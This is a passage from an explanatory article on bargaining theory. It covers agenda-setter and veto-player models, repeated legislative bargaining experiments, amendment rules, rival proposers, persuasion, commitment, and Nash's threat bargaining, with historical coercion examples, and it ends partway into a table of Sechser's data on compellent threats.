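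Ali and colleagues show that the formula φᵀ(*p*) also holds for other voting rules, if φ refers to changes that can pass under the rule. We can therefore use it to work out what happens if someone else has the veto. If voter 3 has it, the setter passes *y* and then has to stop. If voter 2 has it, the setter passes *y* and then *x*. In each case, the person with the veto gets their first choice.

That is a feature of these particular rankings, but the protection is general. If one person with consistent preferences has to approve every change, the final outcome cannot be worse for them than the original fallback. Majority approval does not give the same protection. A majority can prefer *y* to *z*, *x* to *y* and *w* to *x*, and still prefer *z* to *w*, because a different pair of voters supports each change.

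When only one person's consent is needed, extra rounds do not help the setter. The voter who wants 40 and has a fallback of 20 accepts 60 in the first round. Anything this voter prefers to 60 they also prefer to 20, so the setter could already have proposed it. This assumes that the voter's preferences don't change and that only the setter's proposals can change the fallback.

### Why the setter wants a deadline

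The setter's power over a majority depends on knowing which round will be the last. Daniel Diermeier and Pohan Fong, and later Vincent Anesi and Daniel Seidmann, studied versions of the model in which the setter can keep reopening the decision. In Anesi and Seidmann's version, the process ends only when she stops proposing or loses a vote.

In the example with four outcomes, the setter then gets only *y* if she starts from *z*. Once *y* is the fallback, voters 1 and 2 would prefer to move to *x*, but they know that *x* would not last, because the setter would then propose *w*, and voters 1 and 3 would accept it. Voter 2 prefers *y* to *w*, so voters 2 and 3 refuse *x*. With a deadline, the setter could have offered *x* in the last round, when she could no longer change it.

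In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2010) give an example in which three legislators divide ten dollars in whole-dollar amounts. Only the first legislator, the agenda setter, can make proposals, and a proposal needs two of the three votes, including the setter's own. The fallback gives them 3, 3 and 4 dollars, respectively.

If the setter can make only one proposal, she offers to split the ten dollars 7, 3 and 0. The second legislator still gets 3 dollars and accepts. But if the setter will probably be able to reopen the decision, accepting is dangerous because the third legislator would then have nothing to lose, and the setter could propose to keep all ten dollars and win with the third legislator's vote. The second legislator therefore refuses any division that leaves the third with less than 3 dollars, and the outcome is 4, 3 and 3. The chance to reopen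 the decision reduces the setter's gain from four dollars to one.

The second legislator defends the third out of self-interest, because the setter could win over a colleague with nothing by offering very little. But Diermeier and Fong mention other equilibria in which the setter makes proposals partly at random and eventually gets everything. They argue that these equilibria disappear if the legislature must first agree to discuss the issue.

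Ali and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many outcomes and no one is indifferent between any two, extra rounds before a fixed deadline never hurt the setter, but she never does better with no deadline than with a single round. In their example, if the fallback is *y*, she gets *x* with one round but only *y* with no deadline. She may therefore want to create a deadline by provoking a crisis or tying her proposal to something urgent, such as raising the limit on government debt.

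The right model depends on the decision. Legislators must settle a year's budget by a certain date, but they can return to a pension law indefinitely. Even if nobody knows at first when the process will end, the setter may regain her advantage if the date becomes known early enough. In most problems of dividing money under majority rule, she needs only three rounds' notice.

### Holding back now to gain more later

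A proposer may also delay a proposal because the veto holder is about to change. Suppose the fallback is 20 and the current veto holder wants 40, but a successor who wants 60 will take over next year. A board that wants 100 could pass 60 now, but the successor would then refuse any increase. If the board waits, the fallback will still be 20 next year, and the successor will accept 100. Waiting makes the budget 40 lower this year but 40 higher in every later year that the new budget remains in force.

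If the successor instead wants 10, the board should take 60 immediately. It won't be able to pass an increase next year, and the successor can't cut the budget without a proposal from the board. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2016), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, find more generally that proposers hold back when they expect a more sympathetic veto holder and hurry when they expect deadlock. Proposers also hold back if opponents are likely to gain both proposal and veto power, because a large change now would make it easier for those opponents to win support for reversing it.

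Their example of such foresight comes from 1969, when Britain's Labour government tried to weaken the House of Lords, whose membership was partly hereditary. Left-wing Labour politicians led by Michael Foot, who wanted to abolish the chamber, helped defeat the plan. Foot feared that a partial reform would give the Lords more legitimacy and help it survive.

### When the veto holder can also propose

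In these models, the veto holder only responds to proposals. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) studies a committee in which the veto holder sometimes makes proposals too. In every period, a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide a fixed sum among the three members. The proposal passes if the veto holder and at least one other member agree. Otherwise, the previous period's division applies again. Unlike in Ali and colleagues' model, members receive their shares in every period, and there is no last round.

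Suppose the veto holder has 20 and the other two members have 40 each. If the members made a single, final decision and the veto holder proposed, he could offer 40 to one of the others, give the third member nothing, and keep 60. If another member proposed, that member could leave the veto holder with 20 and take the remaining 80.

When the decision is repeated, a veto holder who has won 60 can block any proposal that would give him less. The next time he proposes, he can win the vote of the member who has nothing by offering very little. If that member cares only about the current period, the veto holder can take the whole 100. A veto over repeated decisions therefore protects its holder's gains as well as the share he started with.

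Members who care about the future slow this process down. A member with nothing may be the next to propose, and could then take everything the veto holder doesn't have. A larger share for the veto holder leaves less to take, so the member demands something in return for agreeing to it. Nunnari shows that if the other ordinary member has *s*, the member with nothing demands *s* × δ/(3 − 2δ), where δ is the weight that members give to the next period relative to the current one.

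If the division is 40 for the veto holder, 60 for one member and nothing for the other, the veto holder's share grows as follows:

| Weight on the next period (δ) | After his first proposal | After his second | After his third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 96.25 | 99.1 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 85 | 92.5 |

Proposals by the other members do not reduce the veto player's share in the meantime. With any δ between 0 and 1, his share approaches 100 without reaching it. He may even accept a temporary loss along the way. If he holds 40, the others hold 50 and 10, and δ is 0.75, he will accept 35 in a division that leaves one of them with nothing, because he can later win that member's vote by offering less.

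Giving the veto holder fewer chances to propose also slows the process, but the process stops only if he can never propose. The other members then always offer him exactly what he already has, so his share never changes. His long-run power therefore depends on having both the veto and at least an occasional chance to propose.

Full appropriation is the only division that can last when δ is below 0.6 and all members are equally likely to propose. But if members are patient enough, there are also equilibria in which everyone keeps a share. Nunnari rules these out by requiring that small changes in the fallback have only small effects on what members expect to get, and that proposers choose consistently when the same options are available. Real committees may not meet these conditions.

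### Nunnari's experiment

Nunnari tested the theory with 96 students at the University of California San Diego in 2012 and 2013. They played in committees of three, each with one veto holder, and divided 60 units worth $2 in every round. The computer chose the first fallback at random. Each member wrote a proposal, and the computer picked one for a vote.

After each round, a die roll determined whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was 50% in half the sessions and 75% in the other half, to imitate different degrees of patience. There were 320 games with the 50% chance and 160 with the 75% chance.

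The veto holder's average share rose over the rounds in both groups. It was larger in the group whose games were less likely to continue, and the difference was statistically significant in each of the first six rounds. When veto holders' proposals passed, they gained an average of 12.8 units in that group and 7.7 in the other. As the theory predicts, they had to give more to an ally who had more reason to think about the future.

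Once a veto holder had at least two thirds of the money, the share fell below that level in only 2 or 3 percent of the following rounds. A veto holder can always refuse a cut, so this is weaker evidence for the theory than other members' votes to give the veto holder that much. When the veto holder and one other member shared most of the money, the veto holder got at least two thirds of the total in the next round 24 percent of the time in the shorter games and 14 percent in the longer ones.

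The games averaged only two rounds in one group and four in the other, so they show the direction of the drift better than its end point. In Nunnari's main equilibrium, a division that gives every member at least a quarter of the money lasts only until the next vote, but such divisions survived 55 percent of the time in the shorter games and 80 percent in the longer ones.

One possible reason is that the two members without a veto protected each other, as in Diermeier and Fong's example. Sethi and Verriest model such cooperation in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* and report that their results fit the existing experiments better than earlier models do. They also find that a veto holder can sometimes gain by giving the other members more influence over proposals, because this can break up their cooperation.

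## What limits the proposer's power?

In the basic model, a board that wants 100 gets 80 from a voter who wants 40 when the fallback is 0. The board may get much less if the voter can amend the proposal, choose a rival one, manage without the board or commit in advance to refusing a bad offer. It can also lose part of its advantage if it doesn't know what the voter will accept.

### When the veto holder can amend

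Under a closed rule, legislators can only accept or reject a bill, while under an open rule they can also amend it. A voter who can amend the board's proposal of 80 changes it to 40, and the outcome would be 40 whatever the board proposed.

The board may still decide whether the question comes up, a power known as gatekeeping. If the fallback is 0, the board raises the question because it prefers 40 to 0. If the fallback is 60, it does not raise the question, because any proposal would let the voter cut the budget to 40.

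| Fallback | Outcome under a closed rule | Outcome under an open rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 35 | 45 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 60, because the board stays silent |

The right to amend helps the voter most when the fallback is worst. When the fallback is between 40 and 100, the budget stays the same whether or not the voter can amend.

*The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1987) applies this reasoning to the US Congress. Citing a 1983 article by Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay, it warns that a committee that sends a bill to an open vote may get "rolled", meaning that the amended bill leaves the committee worse off than the fallback. A committee that only moves first can therefore do little more than block bills. Yet committees seemed to have much more influence, and members often voted down amendments that a majority appeared to favour.

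Shepsle and Weingast's explanation is that committees also influenced bills at the end of the legislative process. When the House and Senate passed different versions of a major bill, a conference of members from both chambers negotiated a common text, which each chamber then had to accept or reject without changes. The conference members came almost entirely from the committees that had handled the bill. In Shepsle and Weingast's figures for 1981 to 1983, which leave out a few very large budget bills, only 14 of roughly 2,600 conference places went to members from outside those committees.

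If the board can veto an amended proposal, it can safely raise the question. When the fallback is 60 and the voter amends the proposal to 40, the board can reject the amended version and keep 60. But the veto does not help when the fallback is 0, because the voter knows the board would rather have 40 than nothing. To get 80, the board would have to rewrite the amended text and present it as a final offer, which a conference could do to some extent. The right to amend therefore protects the voter fully only if the board doesn't have the last word.

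Legislatures sometimes voluntarily give up the right to amend bills. Diermeier, Prato and Vlaicu summarise Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel's argument that a closed rule encourages a committee to study a subject and share what it learns. A voter might prefer a well-researched plan that costs 50 to a careless one that costs 40.

The proposer's power also depends on when the legislature gives up its right to amend. In the model in *Committee proposals and restrictive rules* (Banks 1999), the majority chooses between an open and a closed rule after it has seen the bill. When the bill covers more than one issue, the majority almost always chooses the closed rule, but the outcome can be very close to what an open rule would have produced, because the committee has to write a bill that the majority is content not to amend. A record of closed rules is therefore weak evidence that committees got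 their way.

### Rival proposers

Competition can protect a voter who cannot amend proposals. Suppose a second proposer wants a budget of 10, and the voter can choose either proposal or the fallback of 0. If the board proposes 80, the rival can win with 10, which is closer to the voter's preferred budget of 40. The board could beat 10 by proposing 65, but then the rival could win with 20. Each proposer has a reason to move closer to the voter's preference than the other, until both propose 40.

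A single counterproposal may be enough to limit the proposer's power. *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman 2015) models a legislature in which the minority party has a guaranteed right to offer an amendment to the majority's bill. If the rival who wants 10 can respond once to the board's proposal, a proposal of 60 leads to a budget just above 20, and a proposal of 45 leads to one just above 35. The board therefore proposes 40.

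Competition does less for the voter if both proposers want more than 40:

| What the rival wants | Resulting budget |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 |
| 55 | 55 |
| 70 | 70 |
| 100 | 80 |

A rival who wants 70 can defeat the board's 80 by proposing 70. The board could win with 69, but it prefers 70 to 69, so the competition ends at 70. A rival who wants 100 has no reason to undercut the board, so two proposers with the same aim act like one, even without coordinating.

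The result changes if each proposer cares about winning. Suppose two building firms both want a large budget, but only the firm whose plan the voter accepts gets paid. They undercut each other until the budget reaches 40, unless they agree to keep their bids at 80 and take turns winning. The board would find it harder to make such a deal with a rival who wants a budget of 10. If both value each unit equally, raising the budget from 40 to 80 hurts the rival as much as it helps the board, so the board can't pay the rival enough to cooperate and still gain.

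A rival must also be able to write a serious proposal. *Policy Development Monopolies* examines a proposer whose monopoly comes from skill instead of a legal right, so the voter is free to choose another plan but none is as good. If the board's plan is designed well enough that the voter would accept 15 more for it, the voter prefers it at anything up to 55 over an ordinary plan at 40.

*Competitive Policy Development* (2015) models rivals who invest in the quality of their proposals. Competition forces them to offer the decision maker a better deal, especially when their aims are far apart, because each then works harder to stop the other from winning. Hirsch and Shotts find in *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (2013) that the decision maker benefits from the threat of competition even when one side almost always wins, so counting how often the weaker rival wins would understate its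 value to the decision maker.

### What the veto holder can do alone

The voter may be able to improve on the fallback without the board. Suppose they could get the county to run basic classes, which would be as good for them as a budget of 25. Refusing the board's offer would then leave them 15 away from their ideal instead of 40, so the largest budget they would accept, and therefore the outcome, would fall from 80 to 55. Oregon's safety net, created by law, had a similar effect.

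An outside option like this is worth less if it takes time or money to use. Suppose the decision covers five years, and the voter cares equally about each. If the county needs a year to set up the classes, the voter spends one year 40 away from their ideal and four years 15 away. The average distance is 20, so they accept up to 60. The cost of repairing the buildings might bother the voter as much as another 5 units of distance every year.

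| What the voter can do after refusing | Average loss, in units of distance | Highest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 80 |
| Get 25 at once, free of charge | 15 | 55 |
| Get 25 after one year | 20 | 60 |
| Get 25 after one year, with repairs | 25 | 65 |
| Get 25 after three years, with repairs | 35 | 75 |

The voter doesn't have to use the option as long as the board knows about it. If the board thinks the voter is bluffing, it may still ask for 80, and the voter will refuse and turn to the county. *Policy Development Monopolies* suggests that decision makers who depend on a skilled proposer can get better proposals by building their own capacity to develop policy. But staff whose plans nobody adopts can look like a waste of money. If the voter stops paying for them, the board can go back to asking for 80.

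### Not knowing what the veto holder will refuse

So far, the board has known the highest budget the voter will accept. Suppose instead that it knows only that this limit is between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely. A demand of 60 is certain to pass. A demand of 80 passes half the time, and a demand of 100 almost never does.

The board's best demand now depends on what it gets if the voter refuses. If it gets nothing, it asks for 60, which it always receives, because asking for 80 yields only 40 on average. If it knew the voter's limit each time, it would get 80 on average, 20 more than it gets without knowing.

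Now suppose that a refusal leaves the board with something it values as much as a budget of 50, perhaps a grant that the voter doesn't benefit from. Let *d* be the value of a refusal to the board and *x* its demand. The voter accepts with probability (100 − *x*)/40, so the board's average result is:

*d* + (*x* − *d*)(100 − *x*)/40

This is highest when *x* is halfway between *d* and 100, or at 60 if that midpoint is below 60. If *d* is 50, the board asks for 75. The voter refuses whenever their limit is between 60 and 75, which happens 37.5 percent of the time. The board still averages about 65.6, which is more than the 60 it could get for certain.

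Unlike in the basic model, a board that would be hurt more by refusal asks for less to reduce the risk. The voter can therefore gain by making refusal worse for the board, even if the voter's own fallback stays the same.

The voter also has a reason to hide their limit. In the bargaining model of *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), a veto holder does worst when the proposer fully knows their preferences, because the proposer then offers them nothing better than the status quo. But secrecy can leave both sides worse off. If the voter's limit is 70 and the board asks for 75, the voter rejects the proposal and both get the fallback, although both would have preferred 65. This is one reason a menu of options, as Kartik and colleagues propose, can benefit the proposer when a veto is a serious risk.

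### Persuading the veto holder

A proposer may also try to change what the veto holder wants. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models a veto holder who is unsure which policy would be best for them. The proposer can commission a study whose reliability both sides know. In the main version of the model, the veto holder's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the policy's distance from their ideal point, so they accept any proposal at least as close to their expected ideal point as the fallback is.

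Suppose the fallback budget is 20 and the voter doesn't know whether the number of pupils will rise or fall. The voter will want a budget of 70 if it rises and 0 if it falls. If both are equally likely, the average is 35. The fallback is 15 below that average, so the voter accepts at most 15 above it, which is 50.

An accurate forecast would help the board by raising the average budget from 50 to 60. If it showed a rise, the voter would accept the 100 that the board wants, and if it showed a fall, the budget would stay at 20.

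A slightly inaccurate forecast would be even better for the board. Suppose the study predicts a rise whenever one is coming, but also in one sixth of the cases when the number will fall. After a prediction of a rise, the chance of a real rise is six in seven and the average ideal point is 60, so the voter still accepts 100. The study predicts a rise 58 percent of the time, which raises the average budget to about 67. Although the voter fully understands the study, in one case out of twelve they approve 100 when they would have wanted 0, and on average they are no better off than with the fallback.

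Information does not always help the board. Suppose the voter wants either 30 or 50, both above the fallback of 20. Without a study, the voter accepts 60. With an accurate study, the voter accepts either 40 or 80, which also averages 60, so a board that dislikes risk would rather not commission the study. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion helps when the veto holder might want to move in the opposite direction from the proposer and the expected disagreement is large enough.

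The board must also commit to reporting the result truthfully. If it could see the result in private, it would claim that pupil numbers would rise whatever the study found, and the voter would have no reason to believe the claim. An independent body that publishes every result would make the board more persuasive. The voter needs some control over the design of the study to benefit as well.

### Voters who do not know what they are voting on

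In all these examples, the voter can judge how far the proposal is from their ideal point. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) considers voters who know the fallback but not the content of the proposal. Since they can't react to that content, the setter proposes her own ideal point.

Suppose the fallback is 0 and the voter, whose ideal is 40, thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. On average, the proposal would be 26 away from that ideal, while the fallback is 40 away, so the voter votes yes. But the board has proposed 100, which is 60 away, so the voter ends up worse off than with the fallback despite having the right to refuse.

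Voters can protect themselves with simple cues, such as an endorsement from someone they trust. In Lupia's model, the endorser truthfully reveals whether the proposal is above or below the fallback. Suppose a voter's ideal point is 40 and the fallback is 70. With no other information, the voter approves the proposal, because its expected distance from 40 is 26, while the fallback's distance is 30. If the voter learns that the proposal is above 70, they reject it. With a fallback of 0, the endorsement doesn't help, because the voter already knows that the proposal can't be lower. To reject it, they would need to learn that it is above 80.

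Another cue is how much the setter spent to get the proposal onto the ballot. In California, successful campaigns for ballot initiatives spent an average of $755,000 to qualify for the November 1988 election. A setter wouldn't spend that much for a tiny change. Suppose the fallback is 10 and getting a vote costs the board as much as a budget increase of 70 is worth to it. The proposal must then be above 80, so the voter should reject it, though they would have accepted it without this cue.

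Lupia tested the effect of such costs in laboratory elections:

| What voters knew | Votes that matched a fully informed choice | Elections won by the option an informed majority preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the proposal nor any cue | 67% | 55% |
| That the setter had paid to propose | 73% | 86% |
| Everything | 95% | 92.5% |

Knowing about the cost improved individual votes only slightly, but it improved the results of elections a great deal. To study endorsements, Lupia used an exit poll about five competing insurance measures on the 1988 California ballot. Voters who knew what the prominent endorsers wanted but couldn't answer questions about the measures' details voted much like similar voters who could answer them. This suggests that endorsements can replace detailed knowledge, although the two groups may have differed in ways the poll did not measure. The model assumes that endorsers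 are perfectly honest and well informed.

Voters who lack such cues may become too suspicious. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali and colleagues give an example in which a proposer privately sees eight possible plans and proposes one. The average plan benefits both sides, but the plans the proposer likes best harm the responder. The responder has a one in four chance of being able to evaluate the proposal. The proposer offers a mutually beneficial plan about 84 percent of the time, yet the responder accepts only 34 percent of proposals.

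This distrust lowers the proposer's average gain to 0.58. It would be 1.47 if he could commit to offering a plan that benefits both sides whenever one is available, and 0.90 if someone drew a plan at random. He would also gain from helping the responder evaluate plans, up to the point where she accepts every proposal she cannot judge. After that, more scrutiny only makes it harder for him to pass plans that harm her.

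### Committing to refuse

A voter who could commit to refusing anything above 40 would get exactly 40, because the board prefers 40 to 0. But the threat is not credible, since the voter would still be better off accepting if the board offered 70. People who refuse unfair offers out of anger make the threat believable without planning to, but a calmer voter needs some other way to do it.

A voter can limit the proposer's power by giving the veto to someone else. Suppose the voter appoints a treasurer who wants a budget of 20. With a fallback of 0, the treasurer accepts at most 40, so the board proposes 40 and the voter gets their ideal budget. *Policy Development Monopolies* also recommends giving authority to an agent whose preferences counterbalance the proposer's. But the agent shouldn't be too extreme. A treasurer who wants 10 would accept at most 20, and one who wants 0 would refuse any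 increase. The voter must also be unable to overrule the treasurer, or the board will wait for a refusal and offer the voter 70 directly.

A voter can also limit the proposer's power by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Suppose the voter is a mayor, and breaking a promise would hurt her as much as moving the budget 25 units further from her ideal. If she promises to accept no more than 55, the board proposes 55. It can't get more, because a budget of 56 would be 16 units from her ideal and the broken promise would add 25, for a total of 41, which is worse for her than the fallback's 40.

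If she promises to accept no more than 45, the board still proposes 55. She accepts, breaking her promise, and the embarrassment leaves her no better off than she would be under the fallback. A promise gains her nothing if the penalty for breaking it is too small to make her keep it. To hold out for 40, she would need a penalty of at least 40.

Commitments can also prevent good agreements. If no usable school turns out to cost less than 50, a mayor who can't accept more than 40 gets no school, although she would have preferred to spend 50. Ali and colleagues find, however, that a responder's commitment can benefit both sides. A responder who commits to rejecting some acceptable plans can encourage the proposer to offer better ones, and the proposer may gain because the responder is less suspicious of his offers.

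### When both sides commit

The board can commit too, for example by promising the teachers that it will never propose less than 70. If the mayor learns of this before she commits to 40, she should not do so, because 70 is better for her than the fallback of 0. But if both sides have already committed, no proposal can pass and the budget is 0. The board then gets 0 instead of 70, and the mayor ends up 40 away from her ideal instead of 30.

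The mayor may take this risk because she has little to lose. Suppose she must decide without knowing whether the board has committed to 70. If it hasn't, committing to 40 moves the outcome from 80 to 40, a gain of 40 units for her. If it has, she loses only 10 units by committing. She should therefore commit unless she is at least 80 percent sure that the board has already done so.

The board has nothing to gain from a secret commitment. If the mayor has not committed, the board could have had 80 without one, and if she has, it loses the 40 it could have had. It benefits only if she learns of its commitment before she makes her own. Both sides therefore have a reason to announce their commitments early, which makes them more likely to commit before hearing from each other.

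The size of the board's demand also matters. If the board commits to 80 instead of 70, an agreement is no better for the mayor than the fallback, so she loses nothing by committing to 40, even if she is sure the board won't back down. A board that wants to avoid a deadlock should demand little enough that she prefers an agreement to the fallback.

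## What if the proposer also controls the fallback?

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback, so the board can exploit a bad fallback but cannot create one. Suppose the voter wants a budget of 40 and the board wants 100. If last year's budget of 35 continues when they don't agree, the board can get at most 45. But if the board can threaten to close the school instead, and the voter would dislike a closed school as much as a budget of 100, the voter will accept 100.

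A board that controls the fallback can threaten to close the school, but the voter may doubt that it would do so. This problem doesn't arise in the setter model, where the law closes the school automatically. After a refusal, the board would have to choose between a budget of 35 and no school at all, and a board that wants a large school budget would presumably choose 35. If the voter works this out, he will ignore the threat, and the budget will be 45 again.

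### Bargaining with chosen threats

The mathematician John Nash had already studied threats of this kind in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), which extended his earlier theory of bargaining to situations where each side can threaten the other.

Suppose two companies, A and B, can earn 100 from a joint project if they agree on how to divide the money. Neither can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they don't agree, each gets its disagreement payoff, which is what the fallback is worth to it. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement payoffs. If both disagreement payoffs are 0 and A's share is *x*, the product is *x*(100 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 50, so they split the money equally.

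Now suppose A can start a price war in another market, which would cost B 60 and A 20. If A does this whenever they fail to agree, the disagreement payoffs are −20 for A and −60 for B. The product becomes (*x* + 20)(160 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 70. A gets 70 and B gets 30, and each is 90 better off than in a price war.

If both companies value money equally, the general formula is:

A's share = 50 + (B's loss − A's loss)/2

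A threat therefore helps A only if carrying it out would hurt B more than A. If the price war cost each company 60, they would still split the money equally. If it cost A 60 and B only 20, A's share would fall to 30, so A would do better not to make the threat. In the setter model, by contrast, the proposer's own loss doesn't matter.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, summarise Nash's theory as a game with two stages:

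1. Each side independently chooses a threat, and the two threats together determine the disagreement payoffs.
2. The two sides then receive the shares that Nash's solution gives for those disagreement payoffs.

Because the companies always divide the full 100, whatever A gains from a better threat comes out of B's share. Nash showed that the first stage has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same final payoffs. Neither company carries out its threat in equilibrium, but the threats still determine the split.

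A could get much more if it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. B would accept anything better than losing 60, so A could demand the whole 100 and up to 60 of what B already has. The school board's gain stops growing once it gets the budget it wants, but A can keep asking for more as long as B has something left to lose. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that such an agreement can leave the weaker party worse off than if the two had never met.

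### Making the threat believable

Nash's solution assumes that A starts the price war if the talks fail. But once B has refused, starting the price war would cost A 20 and gain it nothing. If B expects A to back down, the disagreement payoffs are 0 again. A then gets 50 by bargaining, or 100 with a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it cannot take what B already has.

B does not have to be certain that A will act. If B thinks there is a one in four chance of a price war, its expected loss from refusing is 15, and A can demand up to 115. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) described this as a threat "that leaves something to chance". A might be unwilling to start a price war deliberately but willing to let its local managers set prices, knowing they could start one. With a one in four risk, a refusal costs A only 5 on average. A smaller risk also does less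 damage on average if B refuses by mistake.

A can also give up its freedom to back down. In an example Schelling's followers often use, two drivers head towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. In the price war example, A could promise its customers lower prices unless the project goes ahead, with a penalty of 30 for breaking the promise. If B then refused, a price war would cost A 20 and backing down would cost it 30, so A would fight. Like the mayor's public promise to refuse a large budget, A's promise works only if the other side learns of it before deciding.

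A company that expects many disputes may fight to protect its reputation. If one price war leads the next partner to accept 30 instead of 50, A recovers the 20 it lost in the next deal and gains from every deal after that. In its last dispute, however, A has no reason to protect its reputation. Partners who know which dispute is the last and are sure that A cares only about money can reason backwards and conclude that A will never fight.

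A little doubt about A's motives can undo this reasoning. If partners think A might be a company that always fights, A can gain by acting like one even if it cares only about money. Abreu and Pearce credit Drew Fudenberg and David Levine with showing more generally, in 1989, that a patient party facing a series of short-lived opponents can do about as well as if it could commit itself in advance, provided the opponents see some chance that it really is committed. Reputation is much less reliable against a single opponent who also plans far ahead.

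Abreu and Pearce study two such far-sighted bargainers, who harm or help each other while they negotiate. Each has a small chance of being stubborn and following a fixed rule. They prove that, as this chance approaches zero, a bargainer who imitates one particular stubborn type can secure almost the share Nash predicted. In the price war example, A would demand 70 in every round, accept nothing less, and keep prices low until B gave in. A does not have to persuade B that it will fight later, because it is already fighting. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) therefore regard enforcing threats as a much smaller problem in repeated bargaining than in Nash's original game.

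Another solution is to make the harm automatic, like the return of United Nations sanctions on Iran. But an automatic penalty can be hard to stop. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) describes how a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam in 1940 and ordered preparations for a raid to make the threat more credible. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives.

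### Threatening to stop doing something

A may be able to harm B without a price war or any other hostile step. Suppose A supplies B with parts, earns 20 from doing so, and could cost B 60 by stopping. The two companies would lose the same amounts as in the price war, so Nash's solution still gives A 70. But if the supply contract expires at the end of the month, B loses the 60 unless A agrees to a new one. Hesitation by A at the last moment would not help B, because the supply stops if A does nothing.

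Schelling thought threats meant to make someone change course were less believable than threats meant to keep things as they are, partly because whoever makes the demand has to move first (Sechser 2011, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, reviews this and other explanations). A supplier whose contract is running out can demand a change without moving first.

A may even have been supplying the parts at a loss of 20, in which case stopping saves it 20. B then has good reason to believe the threat, and Nash's solution gives A 90. But A might have stopped anyway. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, whose work Pauly discusses, distinguishes extortion, in which someone creates a harmful consequence to get their way, from explanation, in which they point out a consequence that would follow from their interests anyway. A supplier that is losing money may only be explaining why it can't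 continue on the old terms, although B has just as much to lose.

Carrying out a threat to stop can be expensive. If A earned half its income from selling parts to B, ending those sales might cost A more than a price war would. B can judge the threat by estimating what A would gain or lose by stopping, including any lost sales and the customers A could find instead.

The harm from stopping also depends on how much B relies on A. Pauly gives the example of Hawaii, which signed a trade agreement with the United States in 1876. The agreement helped Hawaii's sugar growers, but they came to depend on American buyers, which made losing it much worse for them. When it was due for renewal, the United States demanded exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A proposer can therefore worsen the fallback long before any dispute by supplying something so useful that the other side gives up its alternatives.

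A threat to stop also leaves A with more to do after B gives in. A can keep its word about the price war by doing nothing, but it has to go on supplying the parts to keep its word about them. Pauly similarly expects promises to lift sanctions to be harder to believe than promises not to attack, because after an agreement a state that has already imposed sanctions must act to lift them, while a state that has threatened an attack only has to refrain from it.

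### Why giving in may not help

B gains by giving in only if A then stops making demands. Suppose A threatens B with a loss of 60 and demands 30. If A will ask only once, B should give in. If B expects A to repeat the demand twice, B would lose 90 by giving in each time, so it should refuse the first demand.

B may also fear that A will carry out the threat even after getting what it asked for. Let *p* be the chance that A inflicts the loss of 60 if B refuses, and *q* the chance that A inflicts it if B pays. The most that B should pay is 60(*p* − *q*):

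| Chance of harm after refusing | Chance of harm after paying | Most that B should pay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60 |
| 50% | 0% | 30 |
| 90% | 50% | 24 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

An opponent who may be bluffing but will always spare B if B complies can therefore extract more than one who will almost certainly punish a refusal but may punish B even if B complies.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that successful coercion needs both a credible threat and a credible assurance of restraint. Pauly adds that strengthening the threat often weakens the assurance, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. For example, a state that moves troops to its neighbour's border shows that it can attack, but the neighbour may conclude that the state intends to attack even if its demands are met.

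A state may punish an opponent who has already given in, among other reasons to frighten others. In 1975, after Cambodian forces seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the crew's release, as a lesson to anyone else who might take hostages. A reputation for punishing makes a state's threats believable, but it can also make opponents doubt the state's promise to stop if they give in.

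The proposer may also have other demands. In the 1980s, South Africa faced pressure over both its nuclear weapons programme and apartheid. Pauly finds from government records that its leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they gave way only on the nuclear programme. Allies or domestic opponents may also insist on continuing the punishment, and a concession can reveal something that leads to new demands. In the 1990s, Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes but did not fully disclose what it had done. Its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would stay whatever they did, and Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

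Enforceable contracts can solve much of the problem. In Abreu and Pearce's model, an accepted offer becomes a contract that governs everything the two sides do from then on, so B knows exactly what it gets by accepting. Their prediction depends on such contracts, because without them many divisions are possible again, even if each side has a reputation for being stubborn. Companies can usually ask a court to enforce an agreement, but states often have no one who can enforce theirs.

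Sometimes giving in to a threat removes the means of carrying it out. In 2016, Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan threatened to send Syrian refugees on to Europe unless the European Union gave Turkey more help. The EU agreed to pay billions of euros to house and feed refugees in Turkey. Pauly argues that paying for this also weakened the threat.

### How often threats between states succeed

Sechser collected 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another change something and threatened to use military force if it didn't. He left out threats made during a war and threats without an explicit demand. The target fully complied in 87 cases, or 41.4 percent. He then compared the success rates of different kinds of threat:

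| Characteristic of the threat | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
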